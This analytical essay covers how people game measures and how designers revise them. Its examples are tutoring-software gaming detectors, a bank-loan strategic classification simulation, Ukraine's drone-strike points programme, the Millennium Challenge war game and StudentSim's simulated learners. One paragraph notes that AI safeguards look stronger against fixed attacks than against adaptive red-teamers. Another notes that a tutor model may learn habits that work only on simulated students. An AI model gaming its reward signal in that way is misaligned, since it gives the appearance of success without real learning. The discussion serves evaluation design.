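Students usually benefit from the designer's goal, so a tutor can reward the things that cause learning. It can base grades mostly on problems that students solve without help, drawn at random from the whole course, and give everyday practice little weight. Copying answers during practice then gains a student almost nothing. The unaided test has to resemble what the teacher wants students to be able to do, because they will prepare for it. Hiding what the course covers would mostly hurt students who have no older sibling to tell them.

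Customers may want the same things as a shop, a fair price and a working product, but some will take money if it is easy. Random inspection with a real penalty is more useful here than trying to make people honest. With a published refund policy, genuine customers know what evidence to keep. The shop should also avoid paying or judging its assistant by a single figure, such as refunds refused, since that would encourage the assistant to turn away people with broken parcels. When users only want to influence a shared setting, taking the median of their reports can remove the reason to exaggerate.

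Few of these methods work in war. An army cannot lower the stakes for enemy soldiers who are trying to survive. It owes them no explanation of how it chooses targets, and publishing the rule would tell them what to fake. Allowing for deception in advance can help, but planners cannot pay enemy soldiers to take part in an experiment, so they have to estimate from intelligence how hard each trick would be for the enemy. Evidence that is hard to fake deserves more weight. Iraq's missile launches, for example, were much harder to disguise than its launchers.

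Random choice works against an enemy even if the enemy knows about it. Suppose an enemy convoy can take either of two roads each night, and a patrol can search only one. If the patrol keeps to a timetable and the enemy learns it, the convoy will always get through. If the patrol tosses a coin each night, it will meet the convoy half the time, whichever road the enemy chooses and however long it watches. To do better, the enemy has to find out the result of that night's toss, which is harder than learning a timetable and is no help the next night.

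An attacker can occasionally choose a measure that the enemy can defeat only by giving up something the attacker wants it to lose. Such a measure resembles an exam that students can pass only by studying. German submarines in the Bay of Biscay could avoid British aircraft by staying submerged, but this slowed them down, which helped the British because they wanted to hinder the submarines as well as sink them. Hiding tanks from NATO hindered the Yugoslav army much less, because it could drive out civilians without them.

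## Revising the measure and testing it against people who adapt

A measure that works well at first can become less effective as people learn how it works. The designer can then revise it. How much this helps depends on how fast people adapt compared with how often the designer revises the measure.

Suppose that a measure tracks the goal perfectly on the day of each revision, and that its validity then halves every two weeks. If n is the number of halvings between revisions, the average validity is

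(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) / (n × ln 2),

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Revising every two weeks makes n equal to 1 and keeps the average near 72%. Revising every twelve weeks makes n equal to 6, and the average falls to 24%.

Revision also takes work and causes confusion. The last column below charges each revision the equivalent of half a week of a perfect measure.

| Weeks between revisions | Average validity | Average after the cost of revising |
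|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 35% |
| 2 | 72% | 47% |
| 4 | 54% | 42% |
| 12 | 24% | 20% |

At that price, weekly revision is worse than monthly revision. To choose an interval, the designer needs to know how fast validity falls, which is often uncertain. The hit rate of the Excalibur shell halved every 12 days by one account and every 66 days by another. If an upgrade every four weeks had fully restored the shell's accuracy, its average hit rate would have been about 50% of the starting level in the first case and 87% in the second.

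The example is also optimistic because it assumes that every revision fully restores the measure's validity and that people start learning from scratch each time. People who took two weeks to learn to game the old rule may need only one week for the new one.

### Gaming detectors after sixteen years

Companies that make tutoring software can refit mastery estimates at any time, because students' answers supply the data. Gaming detectors need newly labelled examples, which are expensive, so many of them stay in use for years without being checked.

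In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, Levin, Baker and colleagues tested how well a detector works years later if nobody updates it. They trained four kinds of model on 18,737 labelled clips from the 2005 version of the Cognitive Tutor, then tested them on 594 clips from 2021, when the program was called MATHia. As with the earlier detectors, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

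| Model | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005 data, tested on 2021 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The decision tree, which sorts clips through a single series of yes-or-no questions, performed almost as well on the later data. Random forest and XGBoost combine many such trees and did better on data from their own period, but neither was useful on data from sixteen years later. XGBoost did worse than guessing because it tended to rate honest clips as the suspicious ones. A company that had compared the four models on 2005 data would have picked random forest.

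Only 31 of the 2021 clips showed gaming, so each score in the last column could easily be off by 0.1. An error of that size is too small to explain the gap between the decision tree and the other models. But the comparison covers only one program and one pair of dates, so it doesn't establish that simple models always last longer.

Nor does it show that students had found new ways to game, because the company had also changed the software. In 2005 any request for a hint counted as an error, whereas by 2021 only the last hint did, and students had to wait a few seconds between hints. The program had also learned to recognise more common mistakes. The old XGBoost model relied heavily on how the program had classified each answer, and those classifications no longer meant the same thing. Levin and colleagues suspect that these changes mattered more than overfitting to one year's students, though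 they can't separate the causes. If they are right, the designers' changes to the software, including some meant to discourage gaming, broke their detector.

In the study, a few hundred newly labelled clips were enough to show which detectors had failed, so a company could test its detector on a similar sample every year and pay for full retraining only when the score drops.

### When both sides keep adjusting

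Revising a measure faster seems clearly better if people's adaptation is the only thing that changes, but the benefit is less clear when people also respond to the revisions. A single model may settle as it is retrained or may swing back and forth, as the homework app showed, and competition between institutions complicates this further.

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, simulated many banks and loan applicants who adjust to each other over time. As in their other loan model, each bank sets a medium or a high standard, but here banks with the medium standard can't recognise fakes. Banks with the high standard can, but they also refuse good applicants who haven't made an extra effort. That effort costs a good applicant 5, while a bad applicant can improve for 5 or fake for 1. A loan is worth 50 to any applicant. Within each group, strategies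 that earn more than the average become more common.

Couto and colleagues considered a case in which half of the applicants are good, and a bank gains 10 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. From every starting point they tried, all banks became strict, all good applicants made an effort they should not have needed to make, and all bad applicants faked and were refused.

If 85% of applicants are good and a good loan earns 20, there is another possible result, in which every bank has a medium standard and lends to every faker. Per 100 applicants, banks then earn

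85 × 20 − 15 × 50 = 950,

compared with 1,700 when all banks are strict and good applicants meet the standard. When banks and applicants adapted at the same speed, 30% of starting points led to this less profitable result. When banks adapted five times as fast, 52% did.

Banks that revise their standards quickly end up with lenient ones because they give up on strictness too early. A strict standard is profitable only after good applicants have learned to meet it, and until then it turns away good customers. A bank that reacts quickly to those losses lowers its standard before the applicants have caught up. Good applicants then have no reason to make the effort, and any bank that became strict on its own would lose them. Good applicants save 5 each as a result, so faster revision is a mistake only from the banks' point of view.

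In another version, strict banks tell the people they refuse how to qualify. Most starting points then lead to a mixture of medium and strict banks, where bad applicants improve but good ones still make unnecessary effort. From other starting points, the system never settles. When most banks are lenient, bad applicants begin to fake, some banks become stricter, the applicants go back to improving, and the banks relax again. With the first set of numbers, the system cycles around a point where 92% of banks are lenient and 20% of bad applicants fake. Good applicants make no extra effort in this cycle, so endless revision can be better than a stable rule.

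These results are about invented banks with assumed costs. Couto and colleagues note the opposite result in a 2021 model by Zrnic and others with a single institution, where the institution's faster updating reduced the risk for both sides. They think competition between institutions may explain the difference. A designer can't assume from either model that faster updating will help.

### Ukraine's points for drone strikes

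In Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, officials revise the measure while people are using it. Military units film their drone strikes and upload the videos, analysts in Kyiv check them, and the units earn points to spend on drones and other equipment. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, a destroyed tank earned 40 points in 2025 and a damaged one 20. The points are meant to direct crews towards targets whose loss would weaken the Russian army where it is most dangerous.

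#### How analysts verify a strike

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. One usually comes from the attacking drone, whose picture cuts out on impact, and another from a surveillance drone that films the result. This is much stronger evidence than the pilots' reports or body counts used in earlier wars.

The points system also favours strikes that are easy to film, whatever their military value. The opinion article *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) quotes a soldier whose unit flies 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines, where it often can't film the result. Those missions earn no points. A drone pilot describes losing credit because a second drone was busy directing artillery during the strike.

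Video doesn't prove which unit deserves credit either. *Destruction rating*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Censor.net, describes a dispute over a brigade that claimed more destroyed targets in December 2024 than the country's best-known drone units. Other units in the area knew the situation there and questioned how anyone had verified the claim.

#### How the values changed

| Date | Change |
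|---|---|
| By mid-2025 | An infantryman rises from 2 points to 6 |
| September 2025 | An infantryman rises from 6 points to 12 |
| March 2026 | Extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems |
| April 2026 | A drone operator becomes worth twice as much as an infantryman |
| December 2026 | A jet-powered attack drone becomes worth five ordinary ones |

Most of these dates come from Laichter's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026). The sources don't entirely agree, since Shevko already reported a value of 12 for infantry in June 2025 and gives the original value as 3. In 2026 officials also extended the points to snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down drones, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Updated e-Points system*.

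Officials raised the value of infantry partly because the enemy had adapted. The head of Brave1, the government agency behind the programme, told reporters that Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front because drones destroyed them so quickly. It relied instead on small groups of soldiers who slipped through on foot. By then, a scale that mostly rewarded strikes on tanks encouraged crews to hunt targets that had become rarer and less urgent.

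Changing a target's point value can abruptly change which targets crews look for. Suppose a crew needs five drones on average to destroy a tank worth 40 points, and one to hit an infantryman. The tank earns 8 points per drone. If an infantryman is worth 6 points, a crew that wants points will look for tanks, and if he is worth 12, it will look for infantry. Neither comparison accounts for which target is about to overrun a Ukrainian trench.

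The revisions have sometimes been slow. Shevko quotes an officer who complained in June 2025 that killing a skilled drone operator earned only 3.2 points, although operators were a far greater threat than infantrymen. Officials put operators above infantry ten months later, in April 2026. If an infantryman was still worth 12 points by then, an operator's value had risen to 24.

#### What the results show

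Interfax-Ukraine reports official figures for the programme of 819,737 hits with video confirmation in 2025, almost 240,000 of them on soldiers. Hits on soldiers include woundings as well as deaths, and some of the wounded may have returned to fight. Sources also differ on the total for December 2025. ArmyInform's *Record 'ePoints'* (2026) gives more than 33,000 soldiers struck, while a statement by the President of Ukraine (2026) gives 35,000.

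It's harder to tell what the points contributed. The Independent's *Ukraine military using video game-style reward system* reports that units killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, after the reward doubled, which was twice as many as in October 2024. But the programme had barely started in October 2024, and much else changed over those eleven months. From August to September 2025, hits on soldiers rose by 23% and hits on all targets by 10.8%, according to Mezha's *Ukrainian drones increased the destruction of Russian targets by 10.8%*. Those figures imply that hits on other targets rose by about 7%.

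Hits shifted towards infantry at about the time the reward changed, as the designers intended. They might have shifted anyway, because Russia was sending more infantry, which was why the designers changed the reward. Units also used their points to buy more drones, which let them hit more targets of every kind. The minister in charge, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that 90–95% of fighting units took part, which would leave few others to compare them with. Officials could have learned more by introducing the new reward to a randomly chosen half of the units a month before the rest.

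Even an accurate count of casualties doesn't show whether the enemy is losing the war, which was also a weakness of the Vietnam body count. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky set a goal of about 50,000 Russian losses a month, more than the number of replacements. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes one analyst who thought that Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited but that its forces were not shrinking significantly. Another said that killing infantry would not be enough to win.

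#### Whether units chase points

The best evidence of gaming comes from soldiers. One told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and that some deliberately struck already disabled vehicles. Shevko reports that some drone teams chased armoured vehicles while infantry came dangerously close to Ukrainian positions. He adds that some units withheld intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, which left positions exposed.

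These accounts are plausible and describe the behaviour one would expect, but they are few and don't show how common it is. Shevko names no unit that did these things. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a well-known drone regiment, told him that a minority of selfish commanders were to blame, not the points, and described two units that had each insisted the other take the credit for a vehicle. His explanation doesn't really clear the programme, because the reward is still flawed if it works badly with selfish commanders.

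Gusiev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* describes a dispute over why Ukraine has lost its ability to strike deeper behind the front. Ryan O'Leary, an American who commanded a company in a Ukrainian drone brigade, blames a fixation on infantry, while Robert Brovdi blames a lack of resources. Even if O'Leary is right, orders from above could have caused the fixation as easily as points could.

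Other warnings are speculation. In *Gamified War in Ukraine*, Al-Majdalani (2026) applies Goodhart's law to the programme and suggests that crews may waste munitions on targets that others have already hit, but he offers no new cases. In the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), two American military lawyers suggest that a unit might attack on incomplete intelligence to earn equipment, but they argue that the video record should on balance encourage soldiers to obey the laws of war.

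### What revision costs

Revising a measure makes old and new scores hard to compare. Suppose a drone unit destroys 10 tanks and hits 100 infantrymen every month. If a tank is worth 40 points and an infantryman 6, the unit earns 1,000 points a month. If the value of an infantryman rises to 12, the unit earns 1,600 points, 60% more, for the same results. Ukraine's defence ministry publishes rankings based on these points, so a change in values can also reorder the units even if they all perform as before.

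When a measure changes, designers can partly restore comparisons with earlier results by keeping the raw records and rescoring them under the new rule. Rescoring shows what the old behaviour would have earned, but not how people would have behaved under the new rule. Some records can't be rescored. Taking one hint and then solving the step lowered a student's mastery estimate in 2005 but raised it in 2021, so counts of the skills students mastered in those years use different definitions of mastery.

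People who planned around the old rule may also lose out. A unit that spent its points on heavy drones for hunting vehicles has the wrong equipment when infantry becomes worth more. Al-Majdalani warns that units may organise themselves around the scoring and be poorly suited to it when it changes. In civilian settings, a change also raises a question of fairness, because a student who chose her courses under one set of admissions criteria can't go back and choose again. The usual remedy is to give notice, or to let people who have already started finish under the old rule, but that leaves the old loophole open for longer.

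Delay can also hurt the people a designer wants to reward. One Ukrainian commander told Shevko in June 2025 that her unit had been waiting since January for drones it had earned. If rewards take six months to arrive and the values change in the meantime, crews have less reason to trust the current values.

Each revision also creates a new way to game the measure. Now that a jet-powered drone earns five times as many points as an ordinary one, a crew scores more by letting four ordinary drones pass to shoot down one jet, even if the four would have done more damage. There is no report of this happening, but the new value dates only from December 2026. People can game the extra points for innovation more simply, by presenting an ordinary tactic as a new one.

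People can also game the revision process. Shevko reports that the value of infantry rose to 6 points after one of the monthly meetings between Ukraine's commander-in-chief and leading drone commanders. Those commanders know best which targets matter and where the loopholes are, but they also stand to earn the points, so each has a reason to argue for rewarding whatever his unit does best.

### Testing against an opponent who is free to adapt

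Designers could avoid some of these revisions by finding the loopholes before anyone relies on the measure. Ordinary tests are poor at finding loopholes because the people in them follow a script, or have no reason or opportunity to look for any. Customers in the simulation that preceded Anthropic's shop, for example, had no way to ask for a discount.

The American war game Millennium Challenge shows both the value of an opponent who is free to act as he chooses and the difficulty of accepting what he does. US Joint Forces Command held the $250 million exercise in the summer of 2002 to try out new ways of fighting that relied on better information and faster decisions. It combined computer simulation with real troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the enemy side, which represented a country in the Persian Gulf.

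The American side destroyed his communications network, expecting him to switch to telephones and radios that it could monitor. He sent messages by motorcycle instead. When the Americans demanded his surrender, he attacked first with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats and, by the usual account, sank 16 warships in the simulation.

The organisers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They then restricted what Van Riper could do. For instance, they made him expose air defences so that the Americans could destroy them. He gave up his command of the enemy forces in protest and said that the exercise had become scripted.

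Senior officers denied rigging the exercise, saying that thousands of troops were waiting to take part in later stages and that ending it after the first attack would have wasted the remaining days. Defenders have also argued that the simulation placed the ships unrealistically close to shore and didn't represent their defences properly. But the command conceded in its own final report that the limits on the enemy had eventually scripted an American victory.

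Restarting the exercise was reasonable, since one defeat in a flawed simulation doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. But once the organisers restricted Van Riper, an American victory was no longer evidence that the new methods would beat an opponent who could choose his own tactics. The organisers could have recorded the first result, corrected the errors in the simulation and let him try again. If he had won again in a different way, they would have learned more than they did from a planned victory.

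Safeguards on AI systems likewise look stronger against a fixed set of attacks than against attackers who adapt. Fixed tests still help designers see whether a system has improved, because every version faces the same test. The result of an adaptive test depends on the testers' skill, patience and motives, so a system may seem to improve only because this year's testers gave up sooner. Designers can run both kinds of test and report how many people tried to defeat the system, for how long, and whether they succeeded.

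#### Simulated students

Recruiting real people for every test is slow, so researchers are building simulated ones. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate 60 individual people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. For each subject, they first trained a general model on the records of many learners, then adapted a copy to each person's records.

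They judged each simulator by two scores. Fidelity measures how closely it reproduces what the real person did, which in chess means how often it picks the same move. Responsiveness measures how often it reaches the correct answer after a tutor explains a mistake. These were the results for chess:

| Simulator | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4, told to play the part of the student | 0.23 | 0.72 |
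| Maia2, a model that predicts human chess moves | 0.45 | 0.27 |

StudentSim also beat GPT-5.4 on both scores in English and mathematics. Telling a general language model to act like a particular student is therefore a poor way to test a tutor, because the model responds well to advice but makes different mistakes from the student's. Even StudentSim matched the real player's move only about half the time.

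Yang and colleagues then trained a chess tutor by rewarding it according to how a simulated student responded. Human experts rated its advice as more accurate and more personal than that of a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The experts did not measure whether anyone learned from the advice. A tutor trained this way may also pick up habits that work only on the simulated student.

The simulators are limited for this purpose mainly because nobody trained them to misbehave. The responsiveness score compares a simulator's answer with the correct one, not with what the real student did after getting help. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the explanations afterwards, so the real students never saw them. A simulated student who accepts every explanation gets a perfect score, and a tutor that had only worked with such students would be unprepared for real ones who resist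 its guidance.

Researchers could train simulated students on records of real students who abuse hints or press a tutor for answers. These simulated students would reproduce tricks that students already use, but might miss the ones they invent in response to a new tutor. The most useful check would be to rank several tutors using simulated students and compare that ranking with one based on how much real students learn.
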